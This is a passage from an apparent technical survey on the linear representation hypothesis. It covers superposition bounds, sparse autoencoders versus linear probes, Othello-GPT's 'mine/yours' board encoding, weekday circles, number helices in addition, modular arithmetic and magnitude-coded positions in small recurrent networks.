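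Random directions give a simple construction. In a space with many dimensions they are nearly at right angles, so reading one feature picks up only a little interference from each of the others. For yes-or-no features of strength 1 and a cutoff of ½, it is enough if every dot product between two directions is below $1/(2k)$ in size, since $k$ active features then add less than ½. Their bound on random directions implies that suitable ones exist whenever

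$$d > 16k^2 \ln m.$$

For a million features with at most ten active, this gives about 22,100 units. Raising the number of features to a trillion only doubles the number of units, whereas allowing twenty of the million features to be active quadruples it. By the same formula, an ordinary layer of 4,096 units could hold a million features if at most four were active at a time.

The dependence on $k^2$ is nearly unavoidable. Garg and colleagues proved that for $k < \sqrt{m}$, any linear encoding on which a separate cutoff reads each feature without error needs at least

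$$d \ge c\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

units, for some constant $c$. If $d$ is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. There are then so many such pairs that some feature has at least $2k$ others interfering with its readout. At least $k$ of them push it in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ spoils the reading. Passing the weighted sum through an increasing function such as tanh doesn't lower the bound.

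Nonlinear readouts can work with fewer units. Earlier results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of units proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough if an algorithm can search for the sparsest set of features that explains $h$. A threshold readout therefore needs roughly $k$ times as many units.

These bounds require every combination of $k$ features to work. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that a given combination works with high probability when the directions are random. Without noise, and again with a cutoff of ½, the result implies that

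$$d \ge 8k\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

is enough for a failure probability of at most $\delta$. For a million features, ten active at a time and a failure probability of 1%, this is about 1,530 units instead of 22,100. A layer of 4,096 units could handle 26 active features instead of four.

The more generous figure seems closer to what a network needs, since training only rewards it for doing well on typical inputs. But Vompa assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly distributed, and tests the formula on simulated directions. As the paper acknowledges, related features in a trained network, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. These are also the features most likely to occur together. Neither paper shows that SGD finds such an arrangement in a language model, and nobody has a reliable count of how many features are active at once.

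Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles. Accurate reading depends on each reading direction being nearly at right angles to the storage directions of the other features. But if all these vectors have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, a feature's two directions must almost coincide. The possible gap between the two directions is another reason, besides the rescaling that Yao and colleagues described, to distinguish probe weights from intervention vectors.

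### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition, so that a cutoff on one of its own units can read a feature that the original layer spreads over many. It has far more units than the layer it studies. In a common version, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Vf + c,$$

and gradient descent trains it to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping the sum of the activations $f$ small. The training needs no concept labels.

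For the three directions at 120 degrees, an encoder with rows $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and a bias of −0.25 outputs (0.75, 0, 0) when only feature 1 is present, and (0.25, 0.25, 0) when features 1 and 2 are present together. Each feature now has its own unit, and a threshold of zero is enough to detect it. The outputs don't match the features' actual strengths, which makes it harder for the decoder to rebuild $h$.

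As Yao and colleagues note, the decoder could undo any mixing of these units, so only the penalty on $f$ favours them over mixtures. But such a penalty can favour mixtures instead if the features are often active together, as in the example of shape and colour.

In 2025, two groups compared SAEs with ordinary linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and co-workers used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and focused on conditions where SAEs might help, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and a change in distribution between training and testing. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard methods and then from the same set with SAE probes added. SAE probes beat the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results.

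In an update by Lewis Smith and co-workers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. Linear probes on the original activations $h$ were nearly perfect. A single SAE unit could not even fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 SAE units fit them and did well on similar new requests, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ also did worse than those on $h$, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

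A threshold along one direction identified harmful requests very well, but no SAE unit captured the concept. This counts against SAEs as a way to find a single-unit cutoff for a concept chosen in advance. It is only weak evidence against linear representation, because the more successful method was itself a threshold on a weighted sum.

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and co-workers replied in 2025 that these were the wrong tasks. They argued that someone who already has labels for a concept should fit a probe, and that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to label, such as those that distinguish two collections of text. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the hope that SAE units would detect concepts better than probes do.

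Vompa argues that an ordinary SAE could miss features because it computes each one with a single weighted sum and an activation function. The limits on linear readouts therefore apply to it, and a network could store features too densely for it to read. The paper proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several steps. But linear probes have the same limits, so those limits can't explain why SAEs did worse than the probes.

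Another objection to SAEs is that the features they find may not be stable. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that each activation vector is a sparse sum of such features, and prove that under suitable conditions a small SAE recovers the most common ones and larger SAEs add rarer ones. Features of small SAEs should therefore reappear in larger ones, and a broad feature that splits should eventually return as SAEs get larger.

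They tested this on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had matches in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The same comparison using principal component analysis, which picks the directions with the most variance, mostly found no shared features and never more than 15%. In three hierarchies of concepts (word prefixes, places and species), the largest SAEs recovered each level best, though some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned.

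This is good evidence that SAE features are less arbitrary than critics feared. It doesn't address the 2025 comparisons, since a feature can recur in every SAE and still be a worse detector of harmful requests than a linear probe. The theory also assumes that every feature is a direction with a strength, which isn't true of a concept that a network stores as a circle, such as the day of the week.

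## Othello-GPT and the choice of what to decode

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher gave it the wrong labels. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour.

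The network's input is a list of moves such as C5 and D6, without the board state, and it is trained only to predict the next move. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. Its most probable next move was illegal in only 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

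A square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves or if it is one of the four central squares, which start with discs on them. But a disc can change colour several times, so its colour depends on much of the game. The question was whether the network computes these colours and whether a linear probe can read them.

### Probes for black and white

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether it was black, white or empty. Across the network's eight layers, the error rates on held-out data were:

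| Probe | Untrained network (%) | Trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4–23.1 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7–11.3 |

About 47% of the squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would have an error rate of about 26.5%, almost exactly the linear probe's error rate on an untrained network. Training the network lowered the linear probe's error rate by only a few percentage points, but lowered the nonlinear probe's by over 20.

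The nonlinear probe also decoded information that the network uses. Li and colleagues changed the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe's output was a board with one disc flipped, and then let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. The intervention reduced the average count from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The probe was trained on board labels, not on the network's predictions, so it can't have supplied the right moves itself, as the nonlinear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments could.

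Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This looked like a serious counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda soon overturned this conclusion. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how he found a linear representation in the same network after about 20 hours of work. Some neurons seemed to respond only on every other move. One of them was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

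Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. (Martin Wattenberg was also an author of the original paper.) The accuracies across layers were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0 |
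| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6 |

With the new labels, the linear probe reached 99% around the middle of the network. The old labels defeat it because colour combines two facts:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

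Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, which no threshold on those two facts can compute.

Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and suppose the layer stores them along two separate directions, $h = mu + tv$. Black discs have the vectors $u + v$ and $-u - v$, and white discs have $u - v$ and $-u + v$. If all four cases are equally common, the average vector for each colour is zero. Changing a disc from white to black moves $h$ by $2u$ when black is about to move and by $-2u$ when white is, so the parallelism score for colour is −1, the lowest possible. Changing it from "yours" to "mine" moves $h$ by $2u$ in both cases, which gives a score of 1, the highest possible.

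Othello-GPT fits this picture fairly well. Nanda trained one probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Each distinguished black pieces from white ones almost perfectly, and their directions were nearly opposite. He suspects that the original nonlinear probe had learned to extract $m$ and $t$ and combine them, which requires only a couple of hidden units.

The game's symmetry may explain why training would favour "mine" over "black". If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that represents ownership can therefore use one set of rules for both players, while one that represents colour needs two sets or has to combine colour with the turn before applying the rules.

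### Flipping a disc

If later layers read ownership from this direction, adding the direction to the activation vector should have the same effect as changing the disc's owner:

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction for "mine" on one square and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Nanda and colleagues made this change in layer after layer and counted errors in the same way as before, over 1,000 test cases. They also tried to erase discs by pushing in the "empty" direction.

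| Change to the board | No intervention | Nonlinear intervention | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move among the predictions takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at most 5% of the test cases contained a mistake, and an average of 0.02 means at most 1% did.

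This is better evidence that the model uses a direction than the damage caused by deleting it, because many disturbances could make the predictions worse but very few would produce exactly the legal moves of a particular new board. Simple vector addition also worked at least as well as the more elaborate nonlinear method.

The edit doesn't always work so well. In his first experiments, Nanda reversed the activation's component along the direction at a single layer. This usually made the right moves more likely, but sometimes only after he changed the layer or the strength of the edit, and the newly legal moves often remained less probable than the others. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit several layers, perhaps because later layers still receive information from before the edit. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found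 that linear interventions affected the next move only at certain layers, and that the network seemed to develop and use the board about halfway through its layers.

The network doesn't always need the complete board either. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Flipping discs after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected and reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves.

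### When is it fair to change the concept?

Othello-GPT shows that a linear probe can fail because nobody has tried the right labels. But if defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can always ask for another set of labels, no failed probe could count against it. In the extreme case, someone could pick any direction and define the concept as whatever that direction measures.

Nanda and colleagues use gravity to illustrate the problem. Suppose a network that calculates gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be more natural because the law of gravity uses the square. Choosing between distance and squared distance only changes the cutoff in a threshold rule. Replacing "black" with "mine" is a bigger change,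 because no cutoff on one gives the other.

One safeguard is to predict the result before testing for it. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected a nonlinear one. Olah's prediction makes the later result more convincing, but by Nanda's account it didn't name the features, which left some freedom in choosing them.

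New labels should also pass tests that had no role in choosing them. "Mine" and "yours" do well on such tests. The interventions worked, and Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that gathered information only from the current player's moves or only from the opponent's. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on Othello variants with changed rules. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, though somewhat less well in models trained on more than one.

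It also matters that anyone can work out whose disc is whose from the moves, without looking at the network. If a definition needed dozens of special cases chosen to fit the activations, it would act as a nonlinear probe. I would want researchers to report how many definitions they tried, because if they try enough, one will eventually score well by luck.

Finally, new labels need their own baseline. Nanda and colleagues list accuracies of only 34–37% for a probe on an untrained network, which are hard to interpret because always answering "empty" would score about 47%. Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a more useful baseline, which predicts the board from who placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring all the flips. It was 80% accurate for black and white and 81% for "mine" and "yours". When Garg reran the probes on Othello-GPT, the linear probe for black and white scored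 74.5%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes about 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg recommends choosing the concept and the baseline before looking at any probe scores.

Lee and colleagues use Othello-GPT to argue that every claim of linearity should specify its feature. On this view, changing the labels creates a new claim and leaves the old result in place. A single threshold still can't reliably distinguish black from white in Othello-GPT across both players' turns, even though one works for "mine". The original mistake was to infer that the network had no linear representation of the board under any description.

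### One board or many local rules

An accurate probe doesn't show how the network works out the board. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network uses many local rules rather than one short algorithm. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards belonging to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct the result.

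A move in Othello is legal because of a particular line of discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues also treated each neuron as a detector with a cutoff, and found 610 that each detected a group of patterns almost perfectly. The patterns in a group usually all made the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so individual neurons seem to contribute little. In this network, therefore, ownership of a square can be read along a direction in the residual stream, and a cutoff on one neuron can detect a local pattern of ownership.

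In a comment on the report, a reader objects that any fast parallel algorithm would look like a collection of unrelated local checks if one examined its parts separately. A person would update the board after each move, but an eight-layer transformer can't carry out as many as 59 updates in sequence. The network may therefore be using a systematic method that is hard to recognise. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a short algorithm.

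Local rules are also compatible with a single board representation. Many imperfect rules can add their results to the same "mine" direction for a square, and later layers can use the total. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) similarly describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves.

A more direct test of coherence uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board with the same player to move. A network that relies only on the board should allow the same next moves after both. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Keyon Vafa and co-workers in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this kind of test. Most of its games also became invalid when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained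 on random games did not have the same problem.

Cao and colleagues infer that a network can predict legal moves and have an almost perfectly decodable board while mostly relying on memorised patterns. The championship model isn't a good example of that, because in Li and colleagues' tests 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal, and even the nonlinear probe's error in decoding the board never fell below 9.4%. It was also trained on only about 112,000 games instead of 20 million. The comparison suggests that whether training produces a coherent board depends heavily on the data.

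Cao and colleagues also fed illegal moves to the version trained on random games. Linear probes could tell these from legal moves, and could distinguish between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and moving out of turn. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the rules, since it never saw an illegal move in training and any illegal move might produce unusual activations. They didn't test this with interventions. They also mention that linear probes can read the board from similar networks trained on chess, where the task is easier in one respect because pieces never change colour.

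## Weekdays, sums and token positions stored as curves

Relabeling black and white as "mine" and "yours" made Othello-GPT's board linearly readable, but some concepts don't seem to reduce to a single direction however they are labeled. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, including days of the week, which lie on a circle, numbers, which lie on a helix, and token positions, which small recurrent networks encode in a vector's magnitude. The circle contradicts only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, because it lies in a plane and a linear map can still recover its two coordinates. Encoding position by magnitude contradicts the claim that features are directions.

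### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

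To search for such features, they grouped SAE units with similar decoder directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In three of the GPT-2 groups, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century lay on circles in calendar order. All three groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

They then gave larger models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

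To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five directions with the most variance to the point $(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7})$, where $a$ is the number of the day in the prompt. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) was on average 2.58 higher for the new day's answer than for the original one. The difference was 2.01 when they used a plane from the SAE groups, which the SAE had learned without day labels.

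### What a cutoff can do on a circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, in order, on a circle of radius 1. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday projects to 1, Tuesday and Sunday to cos(360°/7) = 0.62, and the other days to −0.22 or −0.90. A cutoff of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest, and the same method works for each of the other days. Other directions and cutoffs separate runs of neighbouring days, such as the weekend.

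No threshold in this plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. A line cuts a circle into at most two arcs, so the yes-or-no answer can change at most twice around the week, and separating these three days would take six changes. A threshold can reproduce 44 of the 128 ways to label the days yes or no. These are the 42 runs of one to six consecutive days, plus "all" and "none". Cover's formula gives the same number for seven points in a plane.

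So a threshold rule can still pick out any single value or unbroken range of values on a circular feature. No such rule works for questions whose answer switches more than twice around the circle, such as whether a month has 31 days.

This limit applies only to the plane. In a wide layer, by Cover's count, small deviations from the plane can make every grouping of the seven days separable, so a probe that identifies Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the full layer would not disprove that the days are arranged in a circle.

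A cutoff that works for isolated words can also fail when the words appear in context. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B's activations for weekdays at the end of 16-token excerpts from web pages. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius. If this scatter is equal in all directions, it is about 0.46 radii along any one line, but the best cutoff for Monday leaves a margin of only 0.19 radii on each side.

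Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues ran each excerpt with all seven days and subtracted the average, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. A fixed cutoff in the plane can't make this correction, but a probe on the full layer might be able to if other directions indicate the shift.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums. GPT-J's activations for a number $a$ contained a part that grew steadily with $a$ and parts that repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Adding a period of 100, they modelled the activation vector as a weighted combination of nine functions,

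$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which circles while it climbs. With four, it combines four circles and a line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this shape by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number and inserting the activation vector that the helix predicts for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activation vector. Inserting an approximation built from the nine directions with the most variance raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

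But the helix doesn't fully account for numbers. On multiplication by 1.5, it recovered 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the directions with the most variance. It also did worse than those directions on integer division and on solving $x - a = 0$.

One cutoff on the helix is enough to determine several useful properties of a number. A cutoff on the line separates numbers above 50 from the rest, one on the part with period 2 separates even from odd, and one on the circle with period 10 picks out any given last digit. But no threshold on the helix's nine functions can pick out the multiples of three. Going through 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, the numbers switch between being multiples of three and not being multiples six times. The parts with periods 2, 5 and 10 are constant on these numbers, so only the line and the wave of period 100 vary, and any combination of those two can cross a cutoff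 at most four times over that range.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use the helix because the straight part alone is too noisy for accurate addition. In GPT-J, they found that layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and that layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into the answer. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$, but they suspect it uses a trigonometric identity, which is easier to study in networks trained only on modular addition.

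### Why modular addition favours circles

Addition modulo $P$ gives the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $P$, just as counting days wraps around after seven. While the layer still stores $a$ and $b$ separately, each adding its own vector to $h$, any weighted sum of $h$ has the form $f(a) + g(b)$, and no threshold on it can detect a particular remainder. With $P = 7$, for example, detecting remainder 0 would require the weighted sum to exceed the cutoff for all seven pairs with remainder 0 but for none of the seven pairs with remainder 1. This is impossible because both sets use every $a$ once and every $b$ once, so the weighted sums add up to the same total over each set.

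Placing each number at the angle $wa$ on a circle, with $w = 2\pi k/P$ for some whole number $k$, turns addition into rotation:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Taking the remainder requires no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Once a layer has computed these products, each answer is a point on a new circle and has its own cutoff if $k$ and $P$ share no factor. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both stages in a network that generates an image of the answer. The attention layer contained the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contained their products.

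Gradient descent also has a reason to settle on one frequency $k$ per unit. A unit's input weights, one for each number, can always be written as a sum of waves. Let $\alpha_k$ and $\phi_k$ be the size and phase of wave $k$, and suppose the unit squares its input, which creates the products in the identity. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the unit's output weight for answer $j$ receives a push of approximately

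$$P\sum_k \alpha_k^2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{P} + 2\phi_k\right)$$

early in training. Products of different frequencies cancel across all the pairs with the same sum, so each input wave strengthens only the output wave of the same frequency. By the same algebra, when the phases match, the input wave grows in proportion to its own size times that of the output wave. A wave that starts twice as large gives the output weights four times the push, so its lead grows.

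In an experiment with 1,024 units and addition modulo 15, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that every unit ended up with a single frequency. But Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that this doesn't always happen when a network has only one unit. Memana also points out that another explanation, based on maximising the margin between right and wrong answers, assumes at least $4(P-1)$ units, or 400 for $P = 101$.

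*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites a series of studies in which the answers formed a circle in two dimensions, whereas neural collapse would spread 101 answers over 100 dimensions. A cutoff can still separate each answer on the circle from the rest, but along the right answer's direction, that answer projects to 1 and its neighbours to 0.998, so a little noise would cause mistakes.

Adding a second circle, on which consecutive answers are ten steps apart, widens the gap. The two projections then sum to 2 for the right answer and at most 1.81 for any wrong one. This may be why networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes.

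Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the month circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, since moving the input from August to September would change the answer under either method. But if the model doesn't need the circle for addition, the circle's presence needs another explanation.

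### Circles from correlated words

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that compression can arrange ordinary one-dimensional features in a circle. They trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia, using far fewer units than there were words. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the other months follow a similar pattern. When correlations depend only on the distance around a cycle, the directions with the most variance are waves. The slowest wave usually has the most variance, and its sine and cosine together place the months on a circle.

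This circle was present in the word counts before any training, and the autoencoder's directions for the months reproduced it. A linear readout still recovered which months were present, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. On this account, each month has its own direction, and the circle comes from fitting twelve overlapping directions into few dimensions. Overlap is useful in this kind of superposition because "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

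The circle should therefore disappear when the network has more units. Prieto and colleagues confirmed this with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six units, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten units, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, the months lost their ordered arrangement before the Roman numerals did.

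In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also trace the month circle to word statistics. The circle survived in word embeddings even after they removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once, presumably the time of year in the case of months.

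Prieto and colleagues concede that this explanation doesn't account for every curve. In modular addition, all pairs of numbers are equally common, so there are no correlations to compress. They found a similar exception in a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

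They call these value-coding features, because the network's calculation depends on the sines and cosines, or the coordinates. Keeping only these directions and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.0% on modular addition and from 97.9% to 93.2% on the map task. Removing these directions instead lowered accuracy to 3.1% and 22.4%.

One could call sine and cosine two separate linear features, which would keep the strong hypothesis nominally true. Engels and colleagues define features in a way that rules this out, because the two values depend on each other. The choice matters less to whether a threshold is enough, since a threshold can separate the same groups of points under either description.

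Whether the weekday circle is a value-coding feature depends on what language models do with it, and an autoencoder trained only to reproduce word lists can't show that. Engels and colleagues found evidence that the models use the plane containing the circle. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports that distances along a fitted curve match the distances between the model's output probabilities.

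These results don't rule out seven separate directions. A readout that picks the day with the largest dot product also depends only on the angle, because doubling the length of $h$ doubles all seven products. Looking at the space between the days helps tell the two accounts apart.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if time is represented as a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

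They then tested prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes along the early–late direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, activations mostly stayed near one of the two days' directions and moved towards the centre, rather than filling the space between the days.

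Gupta and colleagues suggest that steering had smooth effects because the edits were made close to the output. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern came from the scores for the weekday names, and days are discrete, so the result may not extend to concepts like colour. Still, seven overlapping directions now seem to describe weekdays better than a continuous circle does, which makes weekdays a weaker counterexample than modular addition.

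### Token positions coded by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a representation that is much harder to describe using directions. They trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, relatives of the LSTM, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size correctly repeated at least 95% of the test sequences.

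The smallest networks store each symbol along the same direction whatever its position, and mark the position by scaling the symbol's vector. Suppose there are two positions and each symbol is 1 or −1, with

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2.$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A cutoff of 0 is enough to read the first symbol, $x_1$. The second, $x_2$, changes sign at every step down the table, so reading it takes three cutoffs. But once the network has computed $x_1$, it can subtract it, which leaves $0.4\,x_2$, and a cutoff of 0 is then enough. Csordás and colleagues compare this subtraction to peeling an onion.

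A threshold on a weighted sum can't separate long vectors from short ones either, if the vectors can point in any direction. For example, no line separates two concentric circles, because any line with the whole outer circle on one side has the inner circle on that side too. A cutoff on the squared length $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ separates them, but it isn't a linear readout.

To find out which code each network used, Csordás and colleagues trained interventions that should replace particular symbols in its memory. One kind assumed a separate set of directions for each position, another assumed separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and a third added a scaled difference between the two symbols' vectors. Their accuracies in per cent were:

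| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The scaled edits also work on large networks that have separate directions for each position, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. Both linear methods fail on small networks, which is evidence that these networks do something different. With 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and a multilayer probe recovered 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

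Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks lack room for a separate direction for each symbol in each position, which would require nearly 300 directions. But they also trained networks that didn't receive their previous output as input while repeating the sequence. With 64 units, these networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences, so 64 units are enough for a largely linear code. The scaled code depends on feedback, because receiving each output symbol as input lets the network remove that symbol from the stored sequence.

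This code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, but not one where it must be able to look up any position directly. Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether transformers learn anything similar.

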